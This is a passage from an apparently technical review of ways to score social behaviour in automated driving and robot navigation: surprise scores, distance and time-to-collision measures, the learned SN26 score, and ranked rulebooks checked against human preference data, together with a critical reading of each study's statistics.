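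A driver with nobody ahead automatically scores 1 for distance, so drivers who were following another car must have kept the rule less well than the average suggests. For the speed figure, the researchers removed vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit to exclude congestion, which also removed some drivers who were simply slow. They used the three-second gap recommended in the US to stand in for a German law that requires enough room to stop.

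Suppose that 55% of drivers in some situation keep a three-second gap and 45% do not. If we treat this as a choice between two outcomes, following too closely has a Residual Information of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. Suppose also that 5% of motorway drivers change lanes to make room for a car joining from a slip road. Changing lanes then scores log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, which makes it about fifteen times as surprising as tailgating by this measure, though most people would presumably rank the two the other way round.

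Training a car to minimise surprise would therefore teach it to stop making room, while penalising it only slightly for following too closely. Retraining the model used to measure surprise could also change a car's score even if its driving stayed the same. If thousands of identical automated cars joined the traffic, their habits would become common in the recordings and stop being surprising, whether or not people liked those habits.

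### Courtesy and safe gaps in driver models

A good model should give courtesy a higher probability when there is a reason for it, such as a car about to join the motorway. In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested whether three driver models of the time had learned this. The usual measure of prediction accuracy was root mean square error, the square root of the average squared distance between predicted and actual positions. For predictions five seconds ahead, the models' errors were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres on recordings from two US highways, US 101 and I-80.

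All three models almost perfectly reproduced the pattern that the vehicle clearly ahead at a merge goes first. One of them did so while ignoring all other vehicles, so a model can reproduce this pattern without modelling how vehicles interact.

Courtesy was harder for the models to reproduce. On US 101, human drivers already on the highway were more likely to change lanes in the five seconds before a merge if they and the joining car were due at the merging point within a second of each other (p = 0.0367), but none of the three models showed a significant difference. The model with the lowest average error predicted the fewest lane changes. The evidence for the human pattern is modest, because it was the only significant result among five time windows on each of two highways, and the researchers counted every lane change in the window as potentially courteous.

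The study also used only each model's single most likely prediction. If drivers change lanes to make room 10% of the time, a model could give that the right probability and still never predict it. A surprise score uses all the probabilities, so it might do better. One could check this by adding up the probabilities a model gives to lane changes and comparing the total with the number of lane changes drivers made.

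Vehicles also generally came within 0.3 metres of each other more often in the models' predictions than in human driving, though such cases were rare. A model that predicts smaller gaps than people leave could give an ordinary careful driver a high surprise score.

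## Scoring robot navigation by human ratings

Surprise scores reflect what road users usually do, whether or not people like it. Human ratings come closer to measuring what people approve of. Some researchers who study robots among pedestrians use ratings to check whether hand-crafted measures agree with people's opinions, and others use them to train models that predict those opinions.

### Distance, personal space and time to collision

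Most hand-crafted measures of a robot's manners start with distance. In the 1960s, the anthropologist Edward T. Hall divided the space around a person into four zones: intimate (up to about 0.45 metres), personal (up to 1.2 metres), social (up to 3.6 metres) and public (anything beyond). Engineers record the distance $d(t)$ from the robot to the nearest person at each moment of a run lasting $T$ seconds. They then report the smallest distance, or the share of the run that the robot spent closer than some threshold $\delta$:

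$$d_{\min} = \min_t d(t), \qquad \text{intrusion ratio} = \frac{\text{time with } d(t) < \delta}{T}$$

A robot that spends 2 seconds of a 20-second run within 0.45 metres of someone has an intrusion ratio of 10%. If it then waits 20 seconds for a lift with nobody around, the ratio falls to 5%, although it crowded the person just as much. The minimum distance avoids this problem but ignores duration, so a robot that passes someone quickly scores the same as one that stays beside them at the same distance.

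The intrusion ratio also depends on an assumption about how close is too close. Hall based his zones mostly on observations of middle-class Americans, and they describe how far apart people stand when they interact, not how closely a machine may pass. Francis and colleagues advise researchers to state their thresholds and the setting, because a good value depends heavily on both.

Time to collision takes movement into account. With $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ for the relative position and velocity of two agents, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ for their radii, it is the time until they would touch if both kept going straight:

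$$\text{TTC} = \min\{\tau \ge 0 : |\mathbf{r} + \tau \mathbf{v}| \le r_1 + r_2\}$$

If a robot and a person are 6 metres apart and the gap shrinks by 2 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. The score for a run is the shortest time to collision at any moment. This score can penalise a robot that was about to turn and overlook one that passes very close. After the visitor on crutches backed into the doorway, the delivery robot's straight path missed her foot by a hand's breadth, so there was no time to collision to measure.

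Her retreat also improved the robot's score by increasing the distance between them. Measures of responsibility are meant to solve this problem. Francis and colleagues add that the standard measures give no credit for lights or sounds that show people where a robot is going, so a robot that signals can look less considerate than it is.

These measures are still in use. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) evaluates robots by their minimum distance to people and the time they spend in a zone such as the area within 0.45 metres of a person. It calls the second measure "social compliance", so readers need to check whether a high figure is good or bad.

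The paper also computes its social measures only for runs where the robot reached its goal. It reports collisions and timeouts separately, which would otherwise dominate the social scores. But this choice can favour a worse robot. Suppose one robot completes only the 60 easiest of 100 crowded scenes and another completes 95. The second robot's average includes difficult scenes where it had to pass close to people, so it may look ruder.

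Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, compared more than 100 works on robots that learn to navigate by trial and error. They found no standard social measures and an imbalance between technical and human-centred evaluation.

### Social work

A more elaborate measure, social work, adds up the pushes between walkers in the social force model. Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics vs Surveys*, define it as

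$$SW = W_r + \sum_i W_{p,i}$$

Here $W_r$ adds up the size of the forces that people and obstacles exert on the robot along its path, and $W_{p,i}$ adds up the force that the robot exerts on pedestrian $i$ within 5 metres. The measure assumes that these imaginary forces reflect how much the robot disturbs people.

Social work is a sum, so it also depends on time. Suppose a robot exerts an average force of 2 units on someone while passing. If it passes in 1 second, it adds 2 units of work, and if it slows down and takes 4 seconds, it adds 8. The person may well prefer the slower pass. Dividing by the duration of the run removes this penalty, but the robot can then lower its score by waiting somewhere empty, as with the intrusion ratio.

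### Comparing eleven measures with people's ratings

Trepella and colleagues tested whether such measures agree with people. They recorded a real wheeled robot among people in a laboratory in Turin. The eight scenarios included passing in a corridor, overtaking, crossing paths and a blind turn. In one, a curious person followed the robot and got in its way. They ran each scenario three times with different control settings, for 24 runs in all.

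Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched top-down animations of the runs and rated the robot from 1 to 5 on unobtrusiveness, friendliness, smoothness and how well it anticipated collisions. The researchers also computed eleven measures for each run: time to goal, path length, total turning, average speed, average distance to the closest person, the share of time in each of Hall's four zones, and social work in total and per second.

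They then used a clustering program to sort the runs into two groups twice, once by the ratings and once by the measures. If the measures capture what people care about, the two sortings should match. The researchers compared them with the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of runs and asks whether the two sortings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. With $RI$ for the share of pairs on which they agree and $E$ for the share expected by chance, the index is

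$$ARI = \frac{RI - E}{1 - E}$$

Like Cohen's kappa, the index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance. Suppose people's ratings group four runs into {A, B} and {C, D}, while the measures group them into {A, B, C} and {D}. The two groupings agree on three of the six pairs (A with B, A with D, and B with D). Random groupings with the same group sizes would also agree on half the pairs on average, so the index is 0.

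| Measures used to sort the runs | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| All eleven | −0.04 |
| Speed, distance to closest person, time in social zone | 0.42 |
| Speed, distance to closest person, time in intimate and personal zones, social work per second | 0.54 |

With all eleven measures, the match was no better than chance. The researchers then tried all $2^{11} - 1 = 2{,}047$ non-empty subsets, and the best reached 0.54.

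That figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the subset using the same 24 runs they scored it on. If the two groups are of about equal size, an index of 0.54 means that 21 of the 24 runs ended up in matching groups, and 0.42 means that 20 did, so a single run makes a large difference. A random split would match 21 or more runs about once in 1,500 tries, and the researchers tried 2,047 subsets. Many of the subsets overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tries, and luck may not explain the whole result. But the subset needs to be tested on new runs before anyone relies on it.

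The low agreement with all eleven measures may also be partly an artefact of scaling. Trepella and colleagues rescaled each measure within its scenario, so the best of the three runs always got 1, but they only divided the ratings by 5. In a scenario where people disliked all three runs, the least bad one would have low ratings but could still score 1 on the measures. A clustering program would tend to group it with the good runs from other scenarios.

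The results for individual measures don't depend on choosing a subset. Distance to the closest person and time in some of the zones correlated with unobtrusiveness, friendliness and anticipation. Average speed correlated only with anticipation. Social work did not correlate consistently with any of the ratings, although some of the robot's controllers had tried to minimise it. Smoothness was the hardest rating to capture. Only time to goal was clearly linked to it, although the researchers had expected less turning to be linked to higher smoothness ratings.

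Trepella and colleagues also checked that the raters could tell the three runs apart. Average ratings differed significantly between the runs in every scenario, which the researchers treat as evidence of a robust ground truth. With 70 raters, however, an average difference can be significant even if a sizeable minority prefers the lower-rated run.

### How SN26 computes its score

A developer can fit a model to the ratings instead of looking for the right subset of formulas. SN26, released in 2026 with the dataset SocNavData2026, is a learned score of this kind that rates whole runs. Its developers wanted one number that covers both the robot's social behavior and its success at the task. Francis and colleagues had described such scores as the next best option after surveys.

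The dataset began with 4,427 trajectories, of which 182 came from real robots and the rest from simulation. Raters watched top-down videos of the trajectories and rated them on a slider from 0 to 1. After quality checks, 4,402 rated trajectories and 22 raters remained.

Each trajectory comes with a short description of the robot's task, because what people accept from a robot depends on what it is doing. This kind of neural network needs numerical input, so the developers used a language model to answer ten questions about the task from its description. Each answer is a percentile from 0 to 100 that ranks the task against other imaginable tasks. The questions cover urgency, importance and risk, how fast the robot should move, how far it should stay from people, and how much the task would justify bumping into someone.

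Some of these numbers describe the task, but others are already judgments about norms, such as the language model's percentile for how far a robot should stay from people. The human ratings then determine how much weight that input gets. The developers tried five language models in this role, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the best results.

The other inputs describe the run, including the robot's position and speed, its distance to people and objects, any collisions, and whether it reached the goal. They also include several hand-crafted measures, such as intrusions into personal space and time to collision. A recurrent network reads these inputs moment by moment and keeps a running summary in its memory. At the end of the run, a smaller network turns the summary into a score $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared gap between the scores and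 the ratings $y$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

### How closely SN26 matches its raters

The developers held back 211 trajectories, about 50 minutes in total, to test the finished model. They compared SN26 and the hand-crafted measures using the usual correlation and a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the runs.

| Measure | Correlation with ratings | Rank correlation |
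|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at once | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.121 | 0.313 |
| Path efficiency | 0.105 | 0.050 |

No hand-crafted measure had a correlation with human ratings above about 0.42 in absolute value. A linear fit accounts for about 64% of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation) using SN26, and 17% using the best hand-crafted measure. SN26's lead is smaller but still clear on rank correlation.

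Minimum distance shows why it helps to report both ordinary and rank correlations. Its ordinary correlation with the ratings is almost zero, but its rank correlation is among the highest for the hand-crafted measures. An extra metre matters a lot when the robot is 20 centimetres away and hardly at all when it is 5 metres away, and ordinary correlation captures such a nonlinear pattern poorly. The rank correlation for time spent too close also depends on the threshold, weakening from −0.422 at 0.4 metres to −0.341 at 0.6 metres and −0.252 at 0.8 metres.

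The comparison favours SN26 in one respect. SN26 combines dozens of inputs, including several of the measures it is compared with, and its developers fitted it to these raters' opinions. Each of the other measures is a single number that was not fitted to any data. A simple weighted sum of the hand-crafted measures, fitted to the same ratings, would be a stronger baseline. If it scored 0.75, most of SN26's advantage would come from combining measures, and a developer might prefer the sum because its weights are easy to read.

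SN26's mean absolute error on the test trajectories was 0.160, so it would typically give a run that someone rated 0.60 a score of around 0.44 or 0.76. The error was much smaller (0.053) on a set of control questions that many raters had answered, where the developers compared the score with the average rating. Individual ratings contain slips and personal tastes that no model could predict, and averaging removes much of this. SN26 therefore seems to estimate its raters' typical opinion with an error smaller than 0.160, though its scores are less informative about how much opinions vary.

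To find out which inputs matter, the developers removed them one group at a time.

| Inputs removed | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.160 |
| Intrusions into personal space | 0.191 |
| Collisions | 0.190 |
| Success and distance to goal | 0.190 |
| Distances to people, objects and walls | 0.173 |
| Importance, comfort and predictability | 0.165 |
| Urgency and preferred speed | 0.162 |
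| Risk, preferred distances and justified bumping | 0.161 |

SN26 depends most on whether the robot hit anything, came too close to people, or reached its goal. The numbers from the language model barely affect SN26's accuracy. The developers attribute this to the language model's inconsistent answers and expect better models to help.

Other explanations are possible. The three groups of context inputs overlap (an urgent task is usually an important one), so the network could make up for a missing group by using the other two. Removing all three at once would test this. The raters may also have judged mostly by what they saw on the screen, in which case a better language model would not help much.

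### A virus, a fire, an office and a fragile load

The developers also examined how context alone affects SN26. They simulated a robot that had to get past one person standing still, one person walking towards it, or three people standing in its way. The robot took 101 paths, ranging from straight ahead to a wide detour on either side, at speeds from 0.2 to 1.6 metres per second. They scored each run under four descriptions of the robot's task: carrying samples of a deadly virus, fetching a fire extinguisher for a fire it had just detected, checking who was in the office, and delivering fragile objects in a hospital.

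SN26 penalised the highest speed and closeness to people more when the robot carried the virus or the fragile load. For the fire, it gave scores near zero to the slowest runs on every path and penalised close passes less. In the office, it penalised slow driving less, and with one person in the way, scores fell more gradually as the detour got longer.

A fixed threshold of 0.5 metres could not make any of these distinctions. However, the developers judged the results by their own expectations and did not ask raters to score these runs, so SN26 could be adjusting its scores in the right direction but by the wrong amount. For example, most people would probably agree that a robot should hurry to a fire, but they might still object if it brushed against someone on the way.

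The tasks were also unusually dramatic. A task involving a deadly virus leads a language model to give extreme answers, which visibly changes the score, but switching from delivering post to delivering lunch might not change it at all. This would fit the small effect of context in the table above.

The test offers a way to interpret SN26's scores, which come without explanations. A developer whose robot scores 0.4 can change one input at a time, such as the robot's speed or its distance from people, and see which change raises the score most. This shows which inputs affect the score, but not whether a person would give the same reasons for their rating.

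### Few raters, filtered by agreement

SN26 learned from the ratings of 22 people, who must have rated at least 200 trajectories each on average. That is enough to learn their tastes in some detail, but 22 people is a small sample of any community, and one unusual rater can contribute a noticeable share of the data.

The same people rated the trajectories used to train and test SN26, so the test did not measure how well the model would predict other people's ratings. The developers split the data by trajectory and kept variants of the same trajectory together so that the model could not score well by memorizing near-copies. To test whether the score carries over to new people, one could leave out each rater in turn, train the model on the others, and predict the missing person's ratings.

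The developers screened raters for consistency, with thresholds of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 for different checks. If 1 means perfect consistency, these thresholds are low, and raters with quite erratic answers could stay in the dataset. This noise may cause some of the remaining error. Statistical methods can correct for noisy raters, but they cannot recover the opinions of raters who were removed.

The screening also removed raters who disagreed with the majority. This is a sensible way to catch people who move the slider at random to finish sooner, but it can also remove people who answer carefully and hold a different norm.

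Suppose 25 people rate a robot that passes someone at 0.5 metres. Twenty think this is too close and rate it 0.3, while five come from places where people are used to passing closely and rate it 0.8. The average is 0.4. If the filter removes the five, the average falls to 0.3 and the remaining raters all agree. A model trained on their ratings will also look more accurate, because the ratings that were hardest to predict are gone. Agreement and accuracy would improve only because the score now represents the norm of a narrower community.

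Even attentive people disagree about which path a robot should take. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people viewed real scenes in which experts had drawn three or four feasible paths for a robot, and picked the one they would take themselves while respecting social norms. Their choices often clustered around more than one path. Some of this spread may come from the question, which mixes personal preference with social norms, but keeping only the most popular answer would have discarded many reasonable ones.

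A safer way to filter raters is to show each one some videos twice and remove raters who contradict themselves. This catches random answers without requiring raters to agree with the majority. If the remaining raters form distinct groups, the developer can report a score for each group, or at least report the spread of ratings alongside the average.

The range of situations is also narrow, since all the trajectories show one type of task in small indoor rooms. The descriptions give different reasons for the robot's journey, but SN26 was not trained on ratings of robots that queue, share a lift or travel along a pavement. Its score for an outdoor delivery robot would be an extrapolation.

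A useful test of SN26 would be whether it distinguishes good behaviour from bad in unseen data. NavWareSet, a 2026 dataset described by Voxel51, contains robot runs that deliberately follow or violate social norms, recorded from matched starting conditions. A valid score should usually rank the compliant run higher, provided that people agree with the labels.

### Watching a robot and standing next to it

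In both SN26 and the study by Trepella and colleagues, raters saw the robot from above. This view makes distances and speeds easy to judge, but it doesn't convey how it feels when a heavy machine approaches. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that their animations lack the psychological effect of sharing a space with the robot. A person in the corridor also can't see the whole path and may not know that the robot is about to turn.

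*Point of View* (2026) asks people to rate the sociability and disturbance of identical robot trajectories seen from different perspectives. It notes that researchers rarely validate navigation from a first-person view, although that is how people encounter robots.

In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) measured how well outsiders can guess what someone following a robot thinks of it. Sixty people wearing virtual-reality headsets followed a robot through a simulated warehouse. The robot sometimes guided them properly, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. The simulation paused at intervals so that they could rate how competent the robot was, how surprising it was and how clear its intentions were, each from 1 to 5.

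Other people then saw eight-second clips and guessed the follower's ratings, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Some saw a top-down plot of the scene, some saw a reconstruction of the follower's face and some saw both. The researchers also trained several models on the remaining data, of which a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, generally did best. For competence, the results were:

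| Source of the guess | Exactly right | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 21% | 1.75 |
| People who saw the face only | 19% | 1.74 |
| People who saw the top-down plot | 40% | 1.03 |
| People who saw both | 42% | 0.99 |
| Random forest with top-down data | 52% | 0.88 |

Viewers of the top-down plot guessed ratings much better than chance, but they were off by about one point on average, a quarter of the scale. They were better at telling poor ratings from the rest than at guessing the exact number. This is a reason for caution about SN26's ratings, because its raters had a similar view. It doesn't test those ratings directly, since SN26's raters gave their own opinions rather than guessing someone else's.

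A model trained on the opinions of people who were present would avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested their model on each follower in turn after training it on the others. SN26 still needs this kind of test on new people. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every case in a category and raises no false alarms. The average score across the three questions was only 0.25 for predicting exact ratings but 0.62 for telling low ratings from the rest.

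They also took a robot into two buildings at Yale University and asked passers-by to follow it. The 45 who agreed gave 235 sets of ratings. A model trained on the virtual-reality data had an F1 score of 0.56 for telling low competence ratings from the rest, and one trained on the real-world data had 0.61. The scores varied greatly from person to person, partly because each person supplied only about five ratings.

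### Competence is not courtesy

Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation*, used the same virtual-reality data to build a model that people can inspect. Their causal diagram shows four features of the robot's movement that they think affect how competent it seems: its angle to the goal at the start, whether it turns towards the goal, how much it turns in total and whether it gets closer. For each combination of these features, the model uses the data to estimate the probability of a high rating.

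This simple model did slightly better than the random forest. For competence, its F1 score was 0.78 and its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 0.73 and 81.4% for the random forest. Diehl and colleagues count a rating of 3 as low, while Zhang and colleagues do not, so F1 scores from the two papers are not comparable. Researchers can also use the model to explain a low prediction (for example, "the robot turned away from its goal") and to search for the smallest change in movement that would make a high rating at least 90% likely.

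To test these changes, Diehl and colleagues showed 40 people the original and altered movements. The average competence rating rose from 1.96 to 3.59 out of 5, the 83% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. However, the raters watched from above and estimated what the follower would think, a kind of guess that Zhang and colleagues found unreliable. In one of the study's 20 scenes, the altered robot headed towards a wall because the model does not account for walls.

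Diehl and colleagues also left bystanders out of the model to keep it small, and it still predicted competence better than a model that included them. This suggests that the followers were mostly rating whether the robot could find its way. Zhang and colleagues had found that all three of their questions largely measured a single overall impression. That impression is useful for detecting a robot that is lost. It is a poor substitute for a rating of manners, because a robot that drove quickly to its goal through the middle of a conversation might still get the top score.

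People who work in the same room as a robot can better judge its social behaviour. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance in Constrained Spaces*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had pairs of people build block towers in a 3.5-by-3.5-metre space while a robot drove between the workstations. Eighty people in Michigan and Toulouse each worked alongside the robot with five versions of its software in turn, and rated their discomfort and workload after each.

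In Toulouse, people reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly. Scores such as success weighted by path length reward direct routes, so a robot could improve its score while making people less comfortable. The Toulouse result came from an exploratory analysis and did not hold in Michigan, so it needs repeating.

The Michigan participants were more uncomfortable overall, although their robot weighed 24.5 kilograms and the one in Toulouse weighed 227. The researchers suggest that people tended to yield to the large robot but ignored the small one and reached around it. The small robot then got stuck near the workstations and repeatedly blocked them. The researchers cannot separate the robot's effect from differences between the two groups of people. Still, a measure based only on distance would be unlikely to predict this result, because the room was so small that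 everyone regularly entered everyone else's personal space.

The group has published much of this data in *Bi3* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), which contains 10.5 hours of recorded movement from 74 participants, together with their ratings of the robot's competence and of their own discomfort and workload. A successor to SN26 could learn from these people's impressions instead of those of viewers watching from above. It would have far fewer ratings, though, because 37 pairs of participants completing five trials each make about 370 questionnaires. Each questionnaire also covers a whole trial of three to four minutes, so it doesn't show which moment made someone uncomfortable.

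## Ranked driving rules checked against people's preferences

A rulebook is a set of written driving rules in order of priority. When it ranks one path above another, anyone can read the rule that decided the ranking, whereas SN26's scores come without a reason. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* to specify how self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy should behave. Researchers have since tested whether rulebooks' rankings match people's preferences.

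### How a rulebook compares two paths

Each rule has a violation score, which is 0 if a path complies and rises with the seriousness of the violation. For a speed limit, Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time spent over the limit by the largest excess. A car that spends 10 seconds over a 45 km/h limit and peaks at 50 km/h scores 10 × 5, or 50. If every speeding car scored 1 instead, a second at 46 km/h would count the same as an hour at 90 km/h. Cars sometimes have to break a rule, and a car can use graded scores to choose the least bad way to do it.

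Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist who is riding past a parked van. The car can cross the centre line, or stay on its own side and squeeze past the cyclist.

| Rule, highest priority first | Crossing the centre line | Staying on its own side |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | 0 | 0 |
| Keep 1.5 m from cyclists (shortfall in metres) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Stay on your own side (seconds across the line) | 3 | 0 |

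Both paths avoid a collision, so they tie on the top rule and the cyclist rule determines which is better. The path that crosses the line ranks higher, and its three seconds on the wrong side don't affect the result. If the two lower rules swapped places, the path that squeezes past the cyclist would rank higher.

Formally, path $x$ is at least as good as path $y$ if, for every rule $r$,

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{some higher-priority rule } r' \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

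In other words, a path may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one.

A weighted sum would favour crossing the line only if a metre of missing clearance counted for more than 3.75 times as much as a second on the wrong side (3 / 0.8). In a strict ranking, a clearance shortfall of one centimetre outweighs any amount of time on the wrong side.

Rules can also have equal rank, or no ranking relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives property safety and animal safety as an example of two rules that designers might leave unranked. If one path does better on the first rule and another does better on the second, the rulebook may not rank the paths. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) builds on the same definitions and notes that a "rule" can also stand for comfort or a user's preference.

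Censi and colleagues tried ranking clearance above lane keeping, and then the reverse, in the planner of a research car facing a stationary vehicle. With clearance first, the planned path crossed the lane boundary, while with lane keeping first, it stayed in the lane but passed too close to the vehicle. They consider every priority below human safety open to discussion, and think public debate rather than engineers should settle the important ones.

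Experts do not fully agree either. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, partly about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines. The experts consistently put safety first. Several treated obeying traffic law as a strict baseline, but one saw it as a guideline that safety or fairness could override.

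### The Reasonable Crowd

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) published the first large set of preferences for checking such priorities. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios and recruited 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. Each time, an annotator watched two videos of a car handling the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. The annotators made 40,560 choices covering 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

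These choices only rank the drives, whereas Waymo's Rater Feedback Score uses experts' scores for individual paths. The scenarios also covered only sunny weather on two simple maps, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the data do not show what people would prefer in the example of the van and the cyclist.

To combine the choices, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each drive a score $s$ so that

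$$P(\text{drive 1 preferred to drive 2}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}}$$

The drive with the higher score became the correct answer for the pair.

Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these data. It ranked 14 rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians down to staying in lane. It could not be used to choose between the options in 118 pairs, mostly because one option left more clearance on the car's left and the other left more on its right, and the experts had not ranked one side above the other. It matched the annotators' preference in 78.9% of the remaining pairs.

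For the comparison below, a small decision tree filled in the missing verdicts. The other models, including a random forest, learned from the annotators' choices, with only the differences between the two drives' 14 violation scores as inputs. Logistic regression weights the differences and adds them up, while a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them.

| Model | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, near-unanimous pairs | Annotators who did better |
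|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 61.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 70.5% |
| Rulebook with small tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 75.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 86.4% | 76.5% |

The rulebook also performed comparably to a Bayesian network, which models how the rule violations depend on one another. The overall accuracies have margins of error of 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points, so the differences between the readable models are too small to rank them reliably. The rulebook is about four points less accurate than the random forest, which is harder to read.

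In return, the rulebook makes some mistakes impossible. In one pair of drives, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the drive that hit the vehicle. The random forest and logistic regression both ranked hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. A rulebook with pedestrian collisions at the top cannot make that mistake. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, because it counts the mistake as one error in 1,682.

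### What the disagreements revealed

Helou and colleagues looked at pairs where the rulebook and the annotators disagreed, and found several kinds of fault.

Some rules had the wrong settings. One required the car to keep its distance from pedestrians on the pavement, so the rulebook ranked a car that changed lanes to get further away above one that did not. All 14 annotators preferred the car that did not change lanes, which suggests that the required distance was too large. Another rule, for pedestrians on the road, ranked a fast car that left more room above a much slower one that passed closer, but 33 of 34 annotators preferred the slower car. The distance this rule required rose with speed, but apparently not by enough.

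Other rules were missing. The rulebook had none about comfort, and none that required the car to yield to someone on a pedestrian crossing.

The strict ranking caused another problem. One drive passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the alternative strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the close pass higher because driving on the correct side had priority, but all 14 annotators disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. This would also stop a one-centimetre shortfall from deciding the example with the van.

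These diagnoses are the researchers' interpretations, since the annotators did not explain their choices. Speed and comfort were also hard to judge from the videos, which did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened. Helou and colleagues recommend asking annotators to comment after each choice, which would help distinguish a bad rule from a misread video.

### A newer rulebook on the same data

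Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, wrote a new rulebook with 19 rules and tested it on the same preferences. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to prioritise 19 rules, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups. They left out progress and passenger comfort because of the limits of the data. That left five groups, in this order:

1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
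2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, such as keeping clear of other vehicles
4. social interpretability, which makes the car easier for others to predict
5. precautionary measures against possible future risks

This rulebook agreed with the annotators' preference on 80.9% of pairs, against 78.4% for the older one with its decision tree. Tuning settings such as clearance distances raised agreement to 81.8% on scenarios not used for tuning. That almost matches the random forest, so the particular rules and priorities used in 2021, rather than their readability, may explain most of the lower agreement seen then.

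Chang and colleagues also tried three other ways of writing the rules.

| Change to the rules | Agreement | Verdicts changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all clearance shortfalls instead of taking the largest | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Define "front", "left" and "right" by where the car points, not by its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
| Count the car as on the wrong side only if its centre is | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

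The change to "front", "left" and "right" altered only 23 verdicts but changed the deciding rule in 251 pairs, about 15% of them. Two rulebooks can therefore match people's preferences almost equally often, but for different reasons. We cannot tell from the annotators' choices which reason is right. A rulebook's explanation accurately describes how it produced its verdict, but people may have preferred the same drive for another reason.

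### What the 84% figure measures

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people. Helou and colleagues had found that the median annotator agreed with the combined preference on 84.1% of pairs. A rulebook that agrees on 80.9% is only about three points below that, so there may be little room for improvement.

However, the 84% figure mostly describes how divided the annotators were, and a model can score higher. If 12 of 14 annotators prefer the same drive, only 86% of them agree with the majority on that pair, but a model that picks the majority's choice is counted as correct. A model that did so on every pair would score 100%, even though no individual annotator came close.

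The pairs on which people agreed are a better test of whether a rulebook has room to improve, because human disagreement cannot explain errors on them. In 763 of the 1,682 pairs, more than 90% of annotators chose the same drive. The 2021 rulebook with its small tree got about 13% of these wrong, or roughly 100 pairs, while the random forest got about half as many wrong using the same violation scores.

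The practical limit on accuracy is still below 100%, because some pairs have no clear answer. In 180 pairs, neither drive got more than 60% of the votes. A model that guessed on those and got everything else right would score about 95%. A separate figure for the near-unanimous pairs would make the ScenicRules result easier to interpret. If the newer rulebook gets nearly all of those pairs right, its remaining errors matter much less.

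### A separate priority order for each scenario

Chang and colleagues next kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the best order of the other four groups in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.97%, or 85.08% when the search could swap only neighbouring groups.

In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. Under the standard order, swerving or changing lanes to restore the clearance ranked higher, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course, so the search moved social interpretability above the safety-enhancing rules. Chang and colleagues take the overall gain as evidence that people's priorities depend on context.

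That may be true, but the search could also have fitted noise. The five-point gain is about 84 pairs, less than one per scenario. Each scenario has about 18 pairs, and the search could choose among 24 orders.

Suppose two orders disagree on four pairs in a scenario, and the annotators' preference on each pair is as random as a coin toss. Either order would get two right on average. Someone who looked at the answers first and kept the better order would get 2.75 right on average. Over 92 scenarios, luck alone would produce a gain of about four points. The real preferences are less random than coin tosses, but the search had many more orders to choose from.

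Chang and colleagues tested their tuned clearance distances on held-out scenarios but describe no such test for the separate rule orders. Testing those orders on a few pairs held out from each scenario would show how much of the gain holds for pairs not used to choose them.

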